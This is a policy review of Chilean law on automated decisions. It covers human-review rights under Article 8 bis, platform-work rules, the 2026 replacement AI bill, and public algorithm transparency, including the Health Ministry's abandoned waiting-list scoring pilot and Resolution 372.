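The article cites discouraging evidence on this from Ujué Agudo and colleagues, who ran two experiments in which participants judged defendants in several criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Some participants saw the advice before they judged and others only afterwards. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

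That result concerns the order of the steps, which an organisation can change. It could have the reviewer read the file and write down a provisional answer before opening the computer's recommendation. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but neither it nor the bill prescribes this order.

A larger experiment on discrimination, published by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues in 2024, had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. According to Azuaje Pirela and colleagues' summary of the study, oversight can fail because people trust the machine too much, or because they distrust it and substitute their own biases. The researchers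 therefore recommend making the system fair from the start and also checking the overseers.

The article adds two arguments from legal scholars. Johann Laux points out that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. For example, a bank employee who must clear fifty files a day has a strong incentive to agree with the software. Jonas Beck and Thomas Burri observe that people find it hard to judge the quality of an algorithm's output, so overriding it may not improve the decision.

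These experiments do not show that human review is useless, because the reviewers worked from the information the researchers gave them. Under Article 8 bis, the person affected can express a point of view and may supply a fact the system never had, such as that she has already paid a debt. The paper makes a similar point about the GDPR, since many errors come from the information a system used or the weight it gave that information. A reviewer who has heard from the applicant is in a better position than one who only looks at the same score again.

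The article draws on the Spanish data-protection agency's demanding list of conditions for human review. A reviewer needs authority, training, freedom from pressure inside the organisation, and enough time and information for each decision. The reviewer must also be able to step in before the decision takes effect. Few organisations that automate to save money will want to pay for all of this. Of these conditions, the bill requires only the technical training.

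The evidence most weakens the authors' argument that human oversight corrects errors. Their arguments from dignity and legitimacy still hold because they do not depend on accuracy, though they have little force if the reviewer just clicks "confirm". Trust becomes a problem in itself, because a reviewer who adds nothing may persuade people to accept a system they ought to question.

Azuaje Pirela and colleagues come close to that conclusion. They warn that oversight could become "a symbolic ritual", and they open the article with a complaint from Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove that the law points to a human and assumes that all is well. They want clear criteria for reviewers' competence, authority and resources, and liability rules for when oversight fails. They also say that separate rules for each sector can create an illusion of control while nobody asks which decisions humans should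 continue to make. They are right to raise that question, but they do not answer it or propose a list of such decisions.

### Drivers and couriers on digital platforms

The authors use platform work to compare a detailed rule with one that has little detail. Platform companies, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, largely use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend workers, so automated decisions affect their workers every day.

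The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 takes the stricter approach. Under Article 10, platforms must regularly assess with workers' representatives how their automated systems affect working conditions, and must employ overseers with the power to override decisions. A human must make any decision to suspend or end the working relationship. Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation and a review, with a written answer within two weeks, even when the software only supported the decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

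The article also faults the directive for limiting some collective rights, such as help from representatives in evaluating the systems, to workers with employee status.

Chile legislated earlier, adding Article 152 quinquies D to the Labour Code through Law 21.431 of March 2022. Workers can ask a platform for their personal data, including their ratings, and it must answer within fifteen working days. They also have a right to data portability, the first in Chilean law. The authorities may inspect the algorithm's programming, its training data and a full explanation of how it makes decisions. In a chapter he wrote alone in 2022, Contreras argued that these rules are based on informational self-determination and on the right to information in collective bargaining.

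The article does not include a right to human review. For example, a courier whose account the app has closed can request her ratings, but the Labour Code does not entitle her to have a person reconsider the closure.

A 2024 report by the Consejo Superior Laboral, which monitors the law, suggests that the existing rights work poorly too. Platforms seemed to disclose their criteria for pay, but workers could not reproduce their pay calculations because rates changed with demand, ratings and package weight. In the regions the council studied, platforms had no offices or representatives to deal with suspensions, accidents or lost rankings. The council knew of no case in which an inspector had obtained access to an algorithm.

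Azuaje Pirela and colleagues conclude that inspection cannot replace a worker's own right to a review. Article 8 bis should provide part of that right, since losing an account usually means losing an income. Until it takes effect, Chilean platform workers have neither the European right to a review nor the general Chilean one.

The authors also say that, in a proper review, the reviewer should check the evidence behind a decision separately from the algorithm's logic. Otherwise, the platform could justify a suspension by saying that the algorithm suspended the worker. The reviewer should then compare the case with similar ones, so that drivers with the same record get the same answer.

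### The replacement text

In August 2026 the Kast government announced that it would rewrite the whole bill. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's version "incongruous" and criticised it for relying on a European law centred on risk prevention and prohibitions. She preferred the examples of the United States and Singapore, which encourage investment and innovation, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026).

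Lincolao argues that the choice between innovation and safety is a false dilemma. In an interview with Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, she objected to debating in fear, "because fear paralyses". She conceded that AI will increase unemployment, and relies on training to deal with it. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) describes her plan as a flexible law without risk categories that would allow development, testing and experimentation at every level. She said that a country that only observes is a passenger.

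This argument is serious because people who have built and tested AI systems are better placed to judge their dangers, so a country that discourages experiments may end up with less safety expertise as well as less industry. Fixed categories can also be crude. Software that sorts job applications and software that reads X-rays raise different problems, and the labour and health authorities already know those fields. Centro de Políticas Públicas UC's *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a Universidad Católica critique of the earlier bill, had already taken a similar view to Lincolao's, proposing to regulate AI by sector and apply general technical standards instead of risk categories.

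The government struggled to agree on its own text. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November that the presidency's ministry, the President's advisers and the finance ministry had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft. One dispute was over letting technology firms immediately deduct the full cost of their investments from taxable income.

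The Senate's science and technology committee waited for the replacement, and when it did not arrive, voted on the existing bill in November. The committee's members unanimously approved the idea of legislating, which sent the bill to the full Senate but did not commit them to its details. They provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

The government met that deadline. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe the replacement as an enabling framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation. It focuses on the state and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works are left for later debate. Minister Lincolao said the text enshrines "the freedom to innovate".

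The old bill already included some of that freedom. As introduced in 2024, it required no certification before a system reached the market, and it allowed public bodies to run controlled test spaces where companies that followed an agreed plan could avoid administrative penalties. The dispute is therefore over the bans, the duties for high-risk systems and the fines.

The replacement only partly addresses the concerns of Azuaje Pirela and colleagues. Its focus on the state fits their interest in having officials answer for decisions about citizens, and sectoral authorities could write the technical standards that the authors find missing. But the authors also warned against fragmented rules, and leaving penalties to other laws risks such fragmentation. The human-oversight duty in Article 8 applies only to high-risk systems, so if the new text drops the risk categories, as Lincolao announced,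 the duty will need another basis. The experts Corvalán (2026) consulted in September for *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* saw the difficulty as cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

Much would then depend on how good the other laws are. The main one for automated decisions, Law 21.719, is not yet in force.

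## Transparency of algorithms used by the Chilean state

Public bodies in Chile use algorithms to help decide who gets a school place or a benefit, but the state keeps no official register of these systems, and no statute in force requires agencies to publish them. Contreras Vásquez and Karina Soto Maturana, a lawyer at a data-protection consultancy, start from this gap in *Transparencia algorítmica y sistema de decisiones automatizadas en salud* (2025). The paper examines one case, a system that the Health Ministry announced in 2019 for ranking patients on its waiting lists.

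### Counting the algorithms

The nearest thing to a register is the Repositorio de Algoritmos Públicos, which GobLab, the public innovation laboratory of the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, opened in 2021. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana write that its March 2025 report counted 127 algorithms, 29 of them in health. But Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, in *Informe nacional de Chile*, give 117 for what appears to be the same report. The lower figure is probably right, because the percentages they quote from the report fit a total of 117 and not 127. No 2026 edition appears to be available.

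Any count of the state's automated systems depends on what agencies admit to having. According to Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, some agencies in the first surveys denied having systems that the press or their own websites had already announced. Hermosilla (2026) notes in *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información* that 2019 requests about seven automated systems produced complete information on only one. In a 2021 study, GobLab, which Hermosilla directs, and the Council for Transparency found no information on agencies' websites about 80% of the systems they detected.

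### Whether Article 8 bis binds public bodies

Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana argue that Article 8 bis, the rule on automated decisions, does not apply to public bodies. Law 21.719 covers these bodies in a separate title, and the last paragraph of Article 21 lists the other provisions they must follow. The list in the Diario Oficial includes the rights of access, correction, deletion and objection but omits Article 8 bis. It also omits Article 15 ter, on impact assessments, although Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana raise the possibility of applying it to the health system's software.

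The paper's reading is the better one, because Congress would have had no reason to write the list if Article 1 already made every provision apply to public bodies. The opposing argument is that Article 1 subjects all processing, including by public bodies, to the law, and that Article 8 bis has an exception for decisions that a statute provides for, which would suit a government agency well.

Their statement that Chile has no statutory duty of proactive publication needs more qualification. Article 21 includes Article 14 ter, the duty to publish information about automated decisions, and Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina conclude that this duty fully binds the administration. So once the law takes effect, agencies will have to publish this information, but only for systems that process personal data, which would exclude software that predicts which roads need repair.

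Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina agree that Article 21 excludes Article 8 bis, but they think the guarantees of Article 8 bis can still extend to any administrative procedure that uses such systems. They also point out that people keep the general right to object. That right, though, covers processing based on legitimate interest, direct marketing, and data from public sources that the controller has no other ground for using. Processing by an agency carrying out its legal functions will seldom fall into these categories.

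Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana instead treat Article 8 bis as a benchmark. They read its safeguards as duties that a controller must meet even if no one invokes them, which matters to a patient who does not know that a score exists. For public bodies, they find a similar standard in the Council for Transparency's Resolution 372, which recommends telling people about their rights to object, to an explanation, to human intervention and to a review. But the resolution refers to those rights as data-protection law grants them, and they read that law as not granting them against the state. A patient therefore could not enforce the benchmark, though an agency could adopt it voluntarily.

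### The waiting-list algorithm

Chile's guaranteed-care scheme (GES) gives patients with any of 87 health problems a legal right to timely treatment. Patients with other conditions join the non-GES waiting lists. Nearly 2.5 million medical and dental consultations were pending on those lists in 2025, with a median wait of about 276 days, according to the Centro de Políticas Públicas e Innovación en Salud's *Listas de Espera quirúrgica No GES* (2026).

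In 2017 the Health Ministry convened a medical commission to look into patients who had died while waiting. Its planning division used the commission's advice and an analysis of those deaths to propose an algorithm with eight criteria:

- the diagnosis, with priority for malignant tumours, liver disease, cardiovascular disease and self-inflicted injuries;
- age and sex, in combination with the disease;
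- chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure;
- earlier stays in hospital;
- the number of referrals the patient already had on the non-GES list;
- whether the patient also had a GES condition;
- the use of three or more medicines;
- the time already spent waiting.

Some of these criteria are value judgments as much as clinical ones. For malignant tumours, for instance, the proposal favoured men and women aged 20 to 45. Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana do not report how many points each criterion carried, so a reader cannot tell whether a long wait could outweigh a diagnosis.

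The Ministry presented the system to health staff around the country in a videoconference on 4 February 2019. The system would give each patient a risk score, and the doctors who set priorities would see patients sorted by that score in Sigte, the Ministry's software for managing waiting times. Four regional health services, three of them in Santiago, were to use it first. The Ministry promised to make the information available nationally within months, but this did not happen.

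The rest of the account comes from official replies to information requests. In 2021 the undersecretariat in charge of the hospital network said it had no algorithm and that health professionals applied written criteria. It gave a fuller answer on 22 November 2023 to a request filed on 2 September, saying that it used no "mathematical" algorithm and could not hand over information that did not exist. It added that the earlier trial was exploratory, ran for less than a year between late 2018 and late 2019, and was never binding on the hospitals.

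Professionals currently check each referral when it arrives, before assigning a priority, and a specialist checks it again at the appointment. Patients with a health priority come first, then those with a GES guarantee, then children in the care of the state's child-protection service.

The authors conclude from this that the celebrated algorithm was a pilot, closer to a software test than to a working system. They still think Article 8 bis would have suited it, since that rule is not limited to solely automated decisions. Elsewhere in the article, however, they say a decision is automated only when it excludes all human influence. The pilot would not meet that definition, because doctors made the final choice. Their first reading, that the rule also covers decisions involving people, fits the statute better.

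### The gaps they found

The authors found only three public documents on the system, all from 2018 and 2019, and could not judge from them whether it had worked. In its management report for 2018, the Ministry announced that the average wait for surgery had fallen from 483 days in March to 385 in December, but it gave no details of the algorithm and no evaluation of its impact. If the trial began only in late 2018, as the undersecretariat later said, it cannot explain most of that fall.

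GobLab's repository still listed the algorithm as in use since February 2019, and the article recommends marking it as discontinued. The article also proposes an up-to-date public catalogue of algorithms with significant effects, including projects still in preparation, as a British parliamentary committee recommended in 2018, and the publication of basic information about pilots. These proposals are sensible, but the article does not specify which body should keep the catalogue or what should happen to an agency that ignores it.

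The abandoned trial shows that a ministry can announce a system and drop it without telling anyone, and that an independent register can then mislead the public for years. One case cannot show whether this is typical, or how often the state hides algorithms or uses them badly, but some other evidence now exists. In September 2025 the Council for Transparency (Consejo para la Transparencia) had someone pose as an ordinary applicant and ask 18 central-government bodies about systems they seemed to be using. Its *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) describes the answers.

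The Council's list included the waiting-list algorithm. The Council put the question to both health undersecretariats, and each forwarded at least part of it to the other. The hospital-network office answered one request late, and the public-health office never answered the part it received. Both said they had no automated decision system, which supports the authors' finding that the pilot is over.

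Other bodies besides the Health Ministry had lost track of their systems. The science undersecretariat had no documents on the design of a "robot" for open data, because the minister's office that developed it had left in March 2022. A regional health service said that private developers had built a system it no longer used, and sent nothing more. The agricultural development institute did not know whether it had any such system. The Council had picked bodies that it already suspected of using algorithms, so these cases do not show how common the problem was across the state.

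The definition of an automated decision system also causes problems. Hospital del Salvador replied that "Laura", its software for managing waiting lists, was not such a system. Resolution 372 defines the term as any computer system that helps, supports or replaces an official's decision, where that decision then becomes an administrative act or has legal effects. This definition is broad enough to make the hospital's answer doubtful. It might even cover the Ministry's current arrangement, which computerises some of the priority criteria, although Contreras Vásquez and Soto Maturana say the standard does not necessarily apply to it.

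### Resolution 372

The Council for Transparency issued Resolution 372 in August 2024, after testing a draft on seven algorithms in four public bodies, according to Índice Latam. In the resolution, the Council asks agencies to add an "algorithmic transparency" section to the website where they already publish information under the Transparency Law, and to update the section at least monthly. It should cover systems that affect fundamental rights or access to services, subsidies and other benefits.

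An agency should first name each system and the procedures that use it, then explain in plain language what the system is for, how it reaches a result and how officials use that result. If the system sorts people into categories or ranks them, the agency should list the categories and explain how the main variables affect them and what leads to a refusal. It should also say whether the system uses personal or sensitive data and where people can complain. A separate recommendation covers contracts, design and development.

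This would have answered most of the questions about the waiting lists. But agencies can ignore the resolution's recommendations without breaking the law. The government had already told ministries and services in a December 2023 circular to inform the public about their AI tools, but the circular does not seem to have changed much.

Agencies have been slow to follow the resolution. When the Council checked in late September 2025, it found ten bodies with the new section, seven of which used it to say they had no systems to report. The other three were the social evaluation undersecretariat, the social security institute and the insolvency regulator. Of the nine bodies that told the undercover applicant they used systems, six had not created the section. These six included the education undersecretariat, whose algorithm assigns school places, and Fonasa, the public health insurer.

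The social evaluation undersecretariat, one of the agencies that took part, disclosed that its socioeconomic rating of households is used in 21 programmes and benefits, including school meals and scholarships. A family that had been refused several of them could then see that the same score might be the reason for every refusal.

### The duty to give reasons

Contreras's project on the limits of automated decisions in the state administration helped fund the waiting-list study, which relies mainly on data-protection and transparency rules. Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina, who teach administrative law at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado, say more about the limits imposed by due process. They argue that Chilean law neither expressly permits nor forbids fully automated administrative decisions, so the general rules apply. An agency must therefore give reasons, allow the person to respond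 and accept court review. The more discretion an official has, the fuller the reasons must be, and they consider some human involvement necessary for complex decisions.

Courts have already enforced algorithmic transparency. Two 2023 rulings by the tax and customs tribunal of Atacama, in northern Chile, concerned property revaluations that the authorities had produced with the help of algorithms without telling the owners. In the December case, the tribunal held that the taxpayer was entitled to know how the authority had calculated the figure. The authority had disclosed important information only in court, which was too late because the owner had been unable to mount a proper defence before then.

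These rulings give taxpayers much of what the right to an explanation would, without Law 21.719. But they come from one regional tribunal, and someone has to sue to benefit from them. A waiting list is also a harder case than a tax bill, because a hospital may never issue a formal decision on a patient's place in the queue, and without one it is less clear what the reasons should be attached to. Publishing the criteria to everyone therefore matters more for waiting lists.

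### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Publishing information about algorithms need not be expensive, though it takes staff time and a small municipality may have nobody who understands the software it bought. Gutiérrez (2026) counts 83 repositories of public algorithms worldwide, 75 of them active, and Chilean ministries already offer agencies a ready-made transparency form, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*. Filling in a form costs little compared with the education undersecretariat's contract for the school-admissions algorithm, which was worth about 121 million pesos (roughly US$118,000). Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025) argues for simple explanations of purpose, logic and impact over technical manuals that nobody understands.

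Evaluation takes more resources, and agencies do less of it. Only four of the bodies in the Council's study supplied results, progress or audit reports. Evaluation also requires good records. Consejo para la Transparencia's *Informe Listas de Espera* (2025) reports that the Health Ministry disclosed the removal of more than 300,000 waiting-list entries at one Santiago hospital in mid-2023. Patients would not learn much from a published formula if the list it sorted was that unreliable.

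Trade secrets are a problem mainly when an agency has signed a contract that doesn't require enough disclosure. Chile's public procurement office advises buyers to require suppliers to explain, in terms the agency can understand, how a system reaches its results. The Council recommends preferring suppliers whose systems allow more transparency. These recommendations don't help with older contracts, and a company may have a fair claim to protect its source code. But a patient mostly needs to know the criteria and their weight, which a public body should be able to state whoever wrote the program. Spanish courts went further in 2025 and ordered the government to give access to the source code of BOSCO, the program that decides who gets help with electricity bills.

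Security and gaming are stronger objections to disclosure when an algorithm looks for fraud, because someone who knew the exact threshold for an inspection could stay just below it. Fonasa refused to release the full criteria of a system that helps it review sick-leave claims, arguing that disclosure could harm its inspections. The social security regulator withheld a manual on similar grounds. Fonasa did provide a summary of how its system works, which is a reasonable compromise if an outside auditor can see the rest.

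The argument is much weaker for waiting lists, because patients cannot easily invent a tumour or a past stay in hospital. One criterion in the 2019 model, the number of referrals, was open to manipulation, since a clinic that knew about it could have moved a patient up the list by sending a second referral. The Ministry could have prevented this by checking for duplicates or dropping the criterion, without keeping the other seven secret.
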